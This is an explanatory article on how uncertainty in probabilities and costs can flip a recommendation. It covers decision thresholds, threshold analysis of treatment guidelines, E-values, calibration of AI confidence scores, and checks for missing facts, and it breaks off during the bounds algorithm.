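# Reporting when an AI's uncertainty is large enough to flip its recommendation

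## How a recommendation depends on probabilities and costs

Many AI systems now give advice. A system may advise a doctor to treat a patient, a bank to block a payment, or a college to offer a student extra support. Its recommendation is the option it picks from a stated set. It is rarely certain when it picks, because the patient may turn out to be healthy or the payment genuine.

Some of this uncertainty makes no difference to the advice. If a treatment is cheap and safe and the disease is deadly, a doctor should treat whether the chance of disease is 40% or 90%. A recommendation is robust if it holds across the plausible range of its inputs, meaning the values that the evidence leaves open, and fragile if it changes somewhere within that range. The difference matters to whoever receives the advice, because a fragile recommendation may justify another test or a second opinion.

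Many systems report a single number for how likely the answer is to be correct. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) studied "typed decision models", which take a situation, a question and a list of options in ordinary language and return a probability for each option. For example, a model asked which department should handle a customer's message might return "billing, 0.97", and software can act on that directly. Large companies have also entered this market. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a study of how such interfaces perform across languages, cites OpenAI's Decisions API and Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft announced in October 2026. The 0.97 doesn't include the cost of a wrong answer, which is needed to work out whether the remaining 3% matters.

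### The decision threshold

The simplest case has two options and one unknown fact. For example, a doctor can treat or not treat, and the patient either has the disease or does not. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) assigns a cost to each of the four combinations. These costs can include money, side effects, distress and lost opportunities. Treating a healthy patient and leaving an ill one untreated are both errors. The cost of an error is the cost of the wrong choice minus the cost of the right choice for the same patient.

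Since the doctor does not know which combination will occur, decision theory compares the options by their expected cost. To find it, multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, and count costs from the right choice, which then costs zero. The two expected costs are:

Expected cost of treating = (1 − p) × cost of needless treatment

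Expected cost of not treating = p × cost of untreated disease

As p rises, treating gets cheaper in expectation and not treating gets more expensive. The two are equal at a single value, p*:

(1 − p*) × cost of needless treatment = p* × cost of untreated disease

Collecting the terms in p* on one side and dividing gives the general formula:

p* = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

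The decision threshold, p*, is the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than holding back. It depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed case to the cost of a needless treatment, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The threshold is 0.5 when the two costs are equal, and it falls as a missed case becomes worse relative to a needless treatment.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Habbema estimates that a patient with a clot has a 10% risk of death in the short term without blood thinners and a 2% risk with them. A patient without a clot has a 1% risk of fatal bleeding on the drugs and no risk otherwise. Failing to treat a clot therefore raises the risk of death by 8 percentage points, and treating a patient who has no clot raises it by 1, so treatment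 reduces expected deaths when the probability of a clot is above a threshold of 1/(1 + 8), or 11.1%. A doctor who thinks a clot unlikely, at 15%, should still treat if short-term deaths are all that count. The threshold depends on the estimates used. If the ratio of benefit to harm could be anywhere from 15:1 to 5:1, the threshold could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%.

The idea comes from a 1975 article by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, the doctor must choose before the diagnosis is certain, and the treatment carries the same cost, such as a risk of complications, for the ill and the healthy. Pauker and Kassirer's second article, *The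 threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing first. This produces two thresholds, and testing is the best choice for probabilities between them.

The formula also applies outside medicine. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check language models' choices in 20 domains. In one case, a student has failed every first-year course. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to intervene before a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091. If unnecessary support were instead ten times as costly as failing to intervene, the threshold would be 0.909. The student's record, and therefore the probability of dropping out, is the same in both versions. If that probability lies between the two thresholds, the recommendation depends only on the costs.

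*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formula requires the probabilities and the costs to be independent of each other. That fails when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. With recurrent blood clots, the new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm, so the classic calculation counts it twice. For such cases, the paper treats the underlying condition as certain and sets a threshold on the risk of the event, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that the treatment prevents. It also reports that clinicians have made little use of the classic model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

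Nixon and colleagues blame the low uptake on the costs, which are often hard to put into numbers. They suggest starting from the probability and asking what cost ratio would justify acting. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease, treatment is justified only if undertreatment is at least 4 times as bad as overtreatment. Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and whose chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics would make sense only if failing to treat her were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and they reach that view without putting a number on either error.

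### Patients A and B

Suppose needless treatment costs 1 and untreated disease costs 4, in arbitrary units. The decision threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. An AI system advises on two patients, and for each one the evidence is consistent with two possible values for the risk of disease.

Patient A's risk is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.80, so its mean is 0.55. Patient B's risk is 0.05 with probability 0.72 and 0.30 with probability 0.28, so its mean is 0.72 × 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.12.

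If the system has to advise now, it should use the mean of the possible probabilities. Howard (1988) argued in *Uncertainty about Probability* that any decision made without further information must rest on this mean. The mean is enough here because both expected costs in the formulas above are linear in p, so averaging the cost over the possible probabilities gives the same result as calculating it at their mean.

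| Patient | Risk of disease | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Treat |
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.20 | Treat |
| A | 0.55 (mean) | 0.45 | 2.20 | Treat |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Do not treat |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Treat |
| B | 0.12 (mean) | 0.88 | 0.48 | Do not treat |

The system recommends treating A and not treating B. Treating A is better at both possible risks, so that recommendation is robust. The recommendation for B is fragile, because not treating is better at a risk of 0.05 but worse at 0.30. Not treating B may still be the best advice available today, since a range of risks that crosses the threshold does not by itself change the choice.

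### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the probability

Two different things are unknown about each patient: whether the patient is ill, and which risk figure is right.

The outcome is still uncertain even when its probability is known exactly. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a person whose risk of dying within five years is 0.3. Of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 will die in that time and 70 will live, but this person cannot know from the figure which group they will be in. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric.

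Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether 0.3 is the right probability. Much of it comes from limited data. Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from the records of 40,830 patients and the other from a random 500 of them. For one patient, the smaller model gave a risk of 0.24, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. If the decision threshold were 0.20, risks at the low end of that interval would lead to one recommendation and risks at the high end to the other.

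Both kinds of uncertainty can appear in a single model. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* reports a 0.443 probability of being sensitised to allergens for people with one pattern of blood markers, which reflects a real mixture of sensitised and unsensitised people. The estimate for a rarer pattern is based on only 36 participants, so that estimate is itself uncertain.

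A missing fact about the case can have the same effect as a small dataset. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Confidence*, Heckerman and Jimison use an example from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which someone must state the probability that a football team will win. The answer depends on whether the star player is suspended, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. Across the eight combinations of these facts, the probability of a win ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, with a weighted mean of 0.53. On a bet with equal stakes the decision threshold is 0.5, so the mean favours betting, but if the star is suspended, the pitch is wet and the bonus falls through, the probability is 0.4 and the bet is a bad one. Heckerman and Jimison measure the person's lack of confidence in the 0.53 by the spread of these values.

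The boundary between the two kinds depends on what someone could still find out before choosing. A perfect test on patient A would replace the 0.30 and the 0.80 with a yes or no, and 45% of the time it would show that A is healthy and needs no treatment. "Treat" is robust for A whichever of the two risks applies, but a test result could still change the recommendation. A claim of robustness should therefore state the range of possible findings it covers.

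### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is a single number that estimates how likely a system's answer is to be correct, without accounting for the costs of error. The more likely answer is "ill" for patient A, with a confidence of 0.55, and "well" for patient B, with a confidence of 0.88. A clinic that used these scores to choose which recommendations to double-check would start with A and leave B alone. Those priorities are wrong, because no risk within A's range would change the recommendation, while there is a 28% chance that B's risk is high enough to make treatment the better option.

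Other formulas for confidence do no better. Laya and Jev, two of the systems that Brom and Weigang tested, use three formulas between them, all called confidence. The first is the largest probability, which is 0.55 for A and 0.88 for B. The second rescales that probability so that an even split scores zero, which gives 0.10 and 0.76. The third uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options, and gives 0.01 and 0.47. With only two options, all three rank cases in the same order because each rises with the largest probability.

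Anyone using a general-purpose language model must also choose where to get the number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers. All of these signals concern whether the answer is right, so none of them includes the costs.

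One can add costs afterwards. Brom and Weigang consider a system that decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. If its confidence scores are accurate, it should decide alone whenever its confidence exceeds 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action). If a wrong action is five times as costly as a review, the cut-off is 0.80, which again sends A to a person and lets the system decide B. This rule gives every wrong action the same cost, even though missing a disease is four times as bad as treating needlessly. Brom and Weigang also describe separate cut-offs for each option, which would fix this but would still ignore the spread of risks behind B's 0.12.

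"Accurate" here means calibrated, so that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the answers a calibrated system gives with a confidence of 0.88, for example, 88% are right. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, cites evidence that they tend to be overconfident and that reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, can make their calibration worse. A system calibrated on one population can also be poorly calibrated on another. Brom and Weigang chose a cut-off for Jev on English text so that 95% of the answers above it would be right, but the cut-off met that standard in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

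Even perfect calibration would not solve the problem of patient B, because calibration describes groups of answers. Take 1,000 patients like B. About 720 have a risk of 0.05, and 36 of those are ill. The other 280 have a risk of 0.30, and 84 of those are ill. In total 120 are ill, so a system that gives every patient a 12% risk is perfectly calibrated. In another group of 1,000 patients, each has a risk of exactly 0.12. Again 120 are ill, and the system's confidence and calibration are the same. "Do not treat" is the better option for everyone in the second group but the worse option for 280 people in the first. Calibration still matters, because comparing a probability with the threshold is no more reliable than the probability itself.

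To distinguish B from a patient whose risk is exactly 0.12, a system has to report something about the recommendation itself. There are three main ways to do this. A flip point is the value of an input at which the recommendation changes while the other inputs stay fixed. For B, it is a risk of 0.20. A flip probability is the chance that the input's true value lies on the other side of the flip point, which is 0.28 for B and zero for A. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before choosing. For A, learning which of the two risks applies has no value because the doctor would treat either way.

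## Finding the value at which the recommendation changes

For patient B, "do not treat" stops being the better option once the risk of disease passes 0.20. Health economists call the search for such values threshold analysis. It works for any number that goes into a recommendation, including costs and study results, and it does not require a confidence score.

### One input at a time

The basic procedure has five steps:

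1. Fix the decision rule. For patients A and B, the rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.
2. Choose one input to vary and hold the others at their best estimates.
3. Solve for the value at which the recommended option and a rival are equally good. This is the flip point.
4. Compare the flip point with the input's plausible range.
5. Name the option that takes over beyond the flip point.

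When step 3 involves more than two options, *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* (Pieters, Strong and colleagues, 2020) sets two conditions for a flip point: two options must tie, and no other option may beat them. A tie between the second-best and third-best options doesn't change the recommendation. An input can also have several flip points, or none.

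For patient B's risk, the flip point of 0.20 lies within the plausible range of 0.05 to 0.30, and treating takes over above it.

If we hold the risk at its mean of 0.12 and vary the harm of untreated disease, treating still has an expected harm of 0.88. Not treating has an expected harm of 0.12 times the harm of untreated disease. The recommendation for B therefore flips when untreated disease counts more than 0.88/0.12, or 7.3, times as much as a needless treatment. If doctors who know the disease put that figure anywhere from 3 to 6, the recommendation is robust to uncertainty about the harm, and it is fragile because of uncertainty about the risk.

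| Patient | Input varied | Current value | Flip point | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk of disease | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.80 | Robust |
| A | Cost of untreated disease | 4 | 0.8 | 3 to 6 | Robust |
| B | Risk of disease | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.30 | Fragile: treat above 0.20 |
| B | Cost of untreated disease | 4 | 7.3 | 3 to 6 | Robust |

The same flip point can often be stated in more than one way. B's 0.12 is an average of two possible risks, with a 28% chance that the higher one applies. That chance would have to reach 60% to raise the average to 0.20. A doctor may find it easier to judge whether B probably belongs to a high-risk group than whether 0.12 is a good average, and then 60% is the more useful flip point to report.

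### Flip points in costs and values

The plausible range of a risk comes from data, but the range of weights given to a harm often comes from people, who may disagree about how bad a side effect is even when they agree on every fact. A flip point of 7.3 lets a patient or doctor choose without giving the harm an exact weight. They only have to decide whether untreated disease is more or less than about seven times as bad as needless treatment. Nixon and colleagues' figure of about 16, for the woman with bacteria in her urine, is a flip point of this kind.

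When money is involved, the value judgement is how much to pay for a given gain in health. Pieters and colleagues studied a model of typhoid vaccination in which each option's net benefit is the health gained, multiplied by what the decision maker will pay per unit of health, minus the extra cost. The options were no vaccination, or routine infant vaccination with a catch-up campaign to either age 5 or age 15. One uncertain input was the probability that a person with typhoid goes to hospital. For Cambodia, at $100 per year of healthy life saved, the best option changed from no vaccination to the smaller campaign at a probability of about 0.06, and to the larger campaign at about 0.085. At $8,000 there was no flip point, because the larger campaign was best throughout. So whether a better estimate of this probability is needed depends on how much the government will pay for health gains.

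### Threshold analysis of treatment guidelines

People who write treatment guidelines have many inputs to vary, because their recommendations rest on dozens of trials that each compare only a few treatments. They usually combine the trials in a network meta-analysis. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, the analysis estimates A against C indirectly and averages that estimate with the results of any trials that compared A and C directly. An error in one trial can therefore affect comparisons that the trial didn't include, and nobody can tell just by looking at the trials whether the error would change which treatment comes out best.

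Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, found out by trial and error. They took each direct comparison in turn, replaced its result with a series of higher and lower values, and reran the whole analysis each time to see whether the best treatment changed. One of their examples was a network of weight-loss programmes based on 25 trials. Low-fat diets came first, with a mean loss of 7.9 kg more than no diet after a year, and low-carbohydrate diets came second with 7.5 kg. There were ten direct comparisons. For six of them, a bias of 5 kg in either direction would have left low-fat diets in first place. The other four had these flip points:

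| Comparison | Observed difference in weight loss (kg) | Flip point (kg) | New recommendation | Evidence quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carb vs moderate diet | 1.07 | 2.07 | Low-carb | Moderate |
| Low-fat vs moderate diet | 1.84 | 0.94 | Low-carb | Moderate |
| Low-fat vs low-carb diet | 0.33 | −0.57 | Low-carb | Moderate |
| Low-carb vs LEARN (a lifestyle programme) | 1.23 | −3.27 | LEARN | Low |

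Caldwell and colleagues treated a bias of up to 1 kg as plausible, so bias in any of the first three comparisons could change the recommendation. They dismissed the fourth because it would need a bias of 4.5 kg. An error that large would also contradict the other trials, because the model fitted the rest of the network badly with the altered figure. This extra check is useful because a value can be consistent with one study and still conflict with the rest of the evidence.

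Caldwell and colleagues' second example compared drugs for preventing hip fractures in people with osteoporosis, and risedronate came first. In 6 of the 16 direct comparisons, a bias of 0.5 or less on the log odds scale would have changed the recommendation. A shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a fracture by 1.65, and they note that past research has found much smaller biases for outcomes as easy to verify as a broken hip. Even the smallest bias that would have changed the recommendation, 0.3, is larger than those found before. The count of six therefore depends on treating biases as large as 0.5 as plausible, and the recommendation would look robust if the limit were set below 0.3.

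Rerunning the analysis for every change is slow. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, replaced the reruns with algebra. In a standard network meta-analysis, changing one result by a given amount shifts each treatment's estimated effect in proportion. For each rival treatment, the change needed to flip the recommendation is then:

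change needed = current lead over the rival / loss of lead per unit change in the result

If the best treatment leads a rival by 0.3, for example, and its lead shrinks by 0.6 for each unit that a trial result rises, the result must rise by 0.5 before the rival catches up. Across all rivals, the smallest such changes in each direction are the bias-adjustment thresholds. Adding each threshold to the observed result gives the two ends of the decision-invariant interval, within which the result can move without changing the recommendation. Sometimes the interval has no limit on one side, usually because a change in that direction only increases the best treatment's lead.

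The analyst can do this for single studies or for all the direct evidence on a pair of treatments. For the second, the analyst needs only the published estimates and their covariances, not the original data.

The method works on large networks. One guideline from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) drew on 100 studies of 41 treatments for social anxiety. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine ranked first. The most sensitive of the 84 direct comparisons was between this treatment and one of its rivals, where the estimated difference in symptoms was −0.88 standard deviations. If the true difference were −0.42, the recommendation would change to individual cognitive therapy. Only five comparisons had thresholds below 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally consider a large effect. Guideline writers could therefore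 concentrate on checking five bodies of evidence for bias instead of 84.

In *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019) add an example in which the rule can recommend several treatments. The rule recommends any drug for preventing migraine that reduces headache days by at least half a day a month compared with placebo and is within half a day of the best drug. Propranolol, amitriptyline and topiramate qualified, with reductions of 1.19, 1.14 and 1.04 days. This set was fragile, because a fourth option, labelled propranolol/nadolol in the analysis, would join it if its monthly reduction were just 0.09 days (about two hours) larger than estimated from its trials.

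Bias in drug trials usually exaggerates the benefit over placebo, but this flip would require the trials to have understated it. Bias is therefore an unlikely cause, although chance could still produce a change that small. Phillippo and colleagues also looked for flips that would remove a drug from the list, arguably the more serious change. They found plausible ones in only two of the 11 studies and suggest checking those two first.

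Threshold analysis has also spread beyond drugs and therapies. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* (Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard, 2022) applied it to programmes that help parents of young children prevent accidents at home. The most intensive programme, which combined education, cheap equipment, fitting and a home inspection, ranked first for getting families to install stair gates and to store household products safely, but only the recommendation for stair gates was robust.

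### Why ratings of evidence quality are not enough

Most guideline groups already report uncertainty with GRADE, a system in which reviewers rate the evidence behind each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low quality. They consider flaws in the studies, imprecision, relevance to the patients in question, disagreement between studies and unpublished results. Caldwell and colleagues argue that these ratings do not show a decision maker whether the recommendation is reliable. Like a confidence score, a rating concerns whether an estimate is right, but not what would happen to the choice if it were wrong.

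In these examples, a comparison's quality rating was a poor guide to whether bias in it could change the recommendation. In the weight-loss network, no plausible bias in any of the four comparisons rated low quality would have changed the advice. The three sensitive comparisons were all rated moderate. In the osteoporosis network, the only comparison rated high quality was among the six where a bias of 0.5 could flip the recommendation. Phillippo and colleagues found no relationship between the ratings and the thresholds in the migraine network either.

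These three networks are too few to show that quality and sensitivity are unrelated in general, and the group that ran the comparisons also developed the alternative. But the argument does not depend on whether they are related. A quality rating alone cannot identify which studies need checking, because a low-quality study is harmless if it has almost no influence on the result, while a good study deserves scrutiny if it decides between two close options.

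Newer versions of GRADE partly solve this problem. *CINeMA* describes a system, broadly based on GRADE, for judging confidence in the results of network meta-analyses. According to Phillippo and colleagues, its software accounts for how much each piece of direct evidence contributes to each estimate. They consider this a clear improvement for people who want to know the size of an effect. However, evidence can strongly influence an estimate without changing which treatment comes out best.

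Threshold analysis still requires judgements of quality, because the algebra gives the flip point but someone has to decide whether the true value could plausibly lie beyond it. A confidence interval accounts only for chance error, and a large, badly designed study can be both precise and wrong. Phillippo and colleagues recommend basing this judgement on assessments of each study's risk of bias and on research into how large such biases tend to be. They concede that this is not trivial, but report that a guideline group managed it in a pilot. Some reviewers have since adopted the method. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, for example, used threshold analysis in place of GRADE and cited NICE's advice on complex networks.

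### The E-value

Another widely used flip point concerns errors that no trial result can reveal. Many studies observe people without assigning them to a treatment. If smokers in such a study develop a lung disease more often, the cause could be smoking or something else more common among smokers, such as dusty work. If the researchers did not measure that other factor, it is called an unmeasured confounder.

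VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to express how strong such a factor would have to be. It is the smallest risk ratio that the confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away the observed association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

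If exposed people have 3.6 times the risk of the disease, the E-value is 3.6 + √(3.6 × 2.6), or 6.66. To explain away this association, a confounder would have to be 6.66 times as common among the exposed and also multiply the risk of disease by 6.66. For a risk ratio below 1, which indicates a protective effect, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that one first takes the inverse.

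The E-value is thus the flip point for the strength of confounding, which the original analysis sets to none. It marks where the conclusion that the exposure has some effect could flip, but a decision may flip with much weaker confounding. Suppose a chemical appears to double the risk of a disease, and a regulator would ban it only if the true risk ratio were above 1.5. Explaining away the whole association would take a confounder with risk ratios of 3.4. Applying the same formula to 2/1.5 shows that risk ratios of only 2.0 could bring the ratio down to 1.5. A report that gave only the first figure would make the case for a ban look more robust than it is.

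Like any flip point, an E-value should be reported alongside the range of plausible values. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, give no cutoff for a large E-value, because it depends on the exposure, the outcome and the confounders already adjusted for. They suggest comparing the E-value with the associations of the measured confounders. If the study left out several important confounders, even a large E-value offers little reassurance.

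They also want researchers to calculate a second E-value, for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) had already recommended this. If the interval includes no effect, the second E-value is 1, meaning that chance alone could account for the finding. Of the 87 articles in a survey that VanderWeele and Mathur discuss, 33 gave the E-value only for the main estimate, and just 34 named a specific confounder that might be missing.

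### Language models and the E-value

In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested whether language models could calculate and interpret E-values. They used 11 results from four published studies, on smoking, back pain, Alzheimer's disease and industrial pollutants. They gave each model the exposure, outcome, measured confounders and effect size, but not the E-value formula.

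ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced all 11 published E-values. DeepSeek V3 made small errors, between −0.01 and 0.23. The first three models must have inverted the risk ratios below 1, a step missing from the paper's printed formula. For a risk ratio of 0.94, that formula gives about 1.18, but the correct value is 1.32.

The models differed more when they had to interpret the numbers. Xiang and colleagues asked whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each result. DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times, for E-values from 1.32 to 4.25, so its answers did not distinguish fragile findings from robust ones. The other three models generally gave more sceptical answers for smaller E-values, but their thresholds differed. For one back-pain result with an E-value of 1.32, Claude chose "highly likely" while ChatGPT and Gemini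 chose "possibly". For a smoking result with an E-value of 3.69, Gemini chose "possibly" while Claude and ChatGPT chose "unlikely".

Nobody knows which of these judgements are right. The smoking study's researchers had considered confounding implausible for all three of their results, whereas ChatGPT and Claude agreed only about the strongest one. Xiang and colleagues regard the models' finer distinctions as a strength, and they may be right, but their study has no independent standard for checking them. Their study is also small. It shows that models released in 2024 and 2025 could mostly do the arithmetic when asked, but because its prompts named the analysis to perform, it doesn't show whether the models would notice by themselves that a piece of advice needed such a check.

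### Changing two or more inputs together

Varying one input at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. For patient B, raising only the cost of untreated disease from 4 to 6, or only the risk from 0.12 to 0.15, does not change the recommendation. With both changes, treating has an expected cost of 0.85 and not treating has an expected cost of 0.15 × 6, or 0.90, so the recommendation changes to treating. This happens even though neither input has reached the value at which it would change the recommendation alone.

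A two-way threshold analysis varies both inputs, so the flip point becomes a line. For a patient with risk p, the options tie when the harm of untreated disease equals (1 − p)/p, again counting the harm of a needless treatment as 1. On this line, the harm of untreated disease is 9 at a risk of 0.10, 5.7 at 0.15 and 4 at 0.20. Treating is better for every combination above the line. B's current values, 0.12 and 4, lie below it, but some combinations within the two plausible ranges lie above it.

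Changing two results together can also alter which option replaces the original recommendation. Phillippo and colleagues (2017) analysed 14 studies of six treatments that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. One study had compared three of the treatments, so a flaw such as a failure to blind patients could have distorted two of its results at once. Raising the first result by 0.12 on the log odds scale would make treatment 4 the recommended option. The second result alone would have to change by an implausible 5.28 to make treatment 5 the best. But raising the first by 0.14 and the second by 0.02 is enough to make treatment 5 the best, because the small second change counts against treatment 4. An analyst who looked at one result at a time would have wrongly named treatment 4 as the replacement in that case.

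The same bias often affects many studies. For example, patients usually know whether they are receiving psychotherapy, which may inflate its apparent benefit in every trial. Biases that push in the same direction can each be smaller and still flip a recommendation. If it would take a bias of 0.6 in either of two results alone, a shared bias of 0.3 in both is enough. In the social anxiety network, Phillippo and colleagues found that the recommendation would change if all trials of drug treatments against inactive controls had overstated the benefit by 0.67 standard deviations. In their later analysis, the figure for psychological treatments was 1.54. A bias that large would mean that most of these treatments were actually harmful, and the researchers therefore considered the recommendation robust to that kind of bias.

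With more than three inputs, there is no good way to draw the boundary. Phillippo and colleagues suggest testing a few combinations that raise a specific concern, or reporting the smallest combined change that would make each alternative the best option.

### Averaging over the other inputs

Step 2 of the procedure holds the other inputs at their best estimates, usually their means. This can give the wrong flip point, and even the wrong recommendation, if the inputs are related to each other or affect the result nonlinearly.

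Suppose that whatever puts patient B at higher risk also makes the disease more severe. If B's risk is 0.05, the harm from untreated disease is 1.67, and if it is 0.30, the harm is 10. The mean risk is still 0.12 and the mean harm is still 4, so multiplying the means gives 0.48 for not treating, as before. But the correct expected harm is 0.72 × 0.05 × 1.67 + 0.28 × 0.30 × 10, or 0.90, which is slightly more than the 0.88 for treating, so B should have the treatment after all. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula requires probabilities and harms to be independent, and their warning applies here too.

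Probabilistic threshold analysis avoids the error by averaging over the other inputs instead of fixing them. For each value of the input being tested, the analyst draws many plausible combinations of the other inputs, calculates each option's net benefit under every combination, and averages the results for each option. The flip point is the value at which the option with the highest average net benefit changes.

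Pieters and colleagues compared the two approaches on typhoid vaccination in Uganda, at $800 per year of healthy life saved. In the one-way analysis, the recommendation changed only once, from no vaccination to vaccination with a catch-up campaign to age 15, when the probability of hospitalisation reached 0.092. The smaller campaign was never the best option. In the probabilistic analysis, the smaller campaign became the best option at 0.060 and the larger one at 0.074. If the true probability were 0.08, the recommendation would be no vaccination under the one-way analysis but the larger campaign under the probabilistic analysis.

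This averaging requires thousands of model runs for every value of the input, so Pieters and colleagues developed a shortcut. They ran the model once for each of 10,000 random combinations of all the inputs, then fitted a smooth curve for each option to show how its net benefit varied with the input of interest. The recommendation changes where the top two curves cross. The shortcut gave flip points of 0.061 and 0.072, close to those from the full method, and ran about 430 times faster.

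The shortcut can also produce flip points that mean very little. In Uganda, it found a flip point for the duration of illness, an input that hardly affects the choice, while the full method found none. When Pieters and colleagues repeated the calculation on 1,000 resampled datasets, only 98 had the same number of flip points, and the uncertainty interval covered almost the entire plausible range. They advise against interpreting a flip point this unstable.

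### How likely and how costly a flip would be

A flip point does not show how likely the true value is to lie beyond it. Patient B has a 28% chance of a risk above the flip point of 0.20. Another patient with the same two possible risks but only a 2% chance of the higher one would have the same flip point and plausible range. A flip probability is needed to distinguish the two patients.

A flip point also doesn't show how much worse the wrong choice would be. A tiny change will reverse the ranking of two almost equally good options, but it hardly matters which one the patient gets. In the clot-dissolving network, a single study compared treatment 6 with the recommended treatment 3 and found a difference of 0.01 on the log odds scale. A change of about 0.01 in favour of treatment 6 would flip the recommendation. This is extremely fragile by the usual definition, yet the change amounts to about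 1% in the odds of death. Phillippo and colleagues say a guideline would probably recommend treatments 3, 5 and 6 alike unless their costs or side effects differ.

For patients like B, the same calculation shows that the wrong choice does more harm the further the true risk is from the flip point. Not treating has an expected loss 0.05 higher than treating if the true risk is 0.21, and 0.50 higher if it is 0.30. A system that reports a flip point should therefore also report how much worse its recommendation would be than the alternative at the far end of the plausible range.

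One remedy for near-ties is to change the decision rule. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, propose recommending every treatment that is at least as good as the standard one and falls short of the best by no more than the smallest difference that matters to patients. Across ten networks from NICE guidelines, this rule recommended a median of five treatments. A more cautious version, which also penalises each treatment by the expected loss from choosing it under uncertainty, recommended up to three fewer. In a network of 13 types of help for people who want to stop smoking, the penalty made almost no difference to which ones beat placebo, because most estimates were so far above placebo that their uncertainty did not affect the choice.

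However, a margin creates a new cutoff, and treatments can fall close to that one too. This is why two hours a month was enough to add a fourth option in the migraine example. Phillippo and colleagues' method can instead keep the single best treatment as the recommendation and count a flip only when another treatment becomes better by a margin that matters to patients.

Caldwell and colleagues prefer to describe the near-tie in words. For the weight-loss network, they would recommend a low-fat diet and add that doctors can also confidently recommend a low-carbohydrate diet to patients who do not want to try a low-fat one.

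## Checking whether missing facts could change the answer

Threshold analysis starts from the current value of each input, but some inputs have none. A patient's record may lack a blood test result because nobody did the test or nobody wrote the result down. An AI system that reads the record then has to work out whether any possible result would change its advice.

Each way of filling in the missing facts is a completion, and a case is determinable if every completion leads to the same recommendation. Suppose a system recommends treatment when a patient's risk of a disease is above a decision threshold of 0.20, but it doesn't know whether a parent of patient A or patient B had the disease. Patient A's risk is 0.80 if a parent had it and 0.30 if not. Both are above the threshold, so the system can recommend treatment without asking. Patient B's risk is 0.30 if a parent had it and 0.05 if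 not, so the system should ask about B's parents before it advises.

### The bounds algorithm

Many medical scores add up points for each finding and sort the totals into categories. For these scores, the check takes only simple arithmetic:

1. Mark each input as present, absent or unknown. "Absent" requires a statement in the record that the patient does not have the finding.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest totals still possible, by giving every unknown input its fewest points and then its most.
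3. If both totals fall in the same category, make the recommendation for that category.
4. If not, ask about an unknown input that could change the category, and return to step 2 with the answer.

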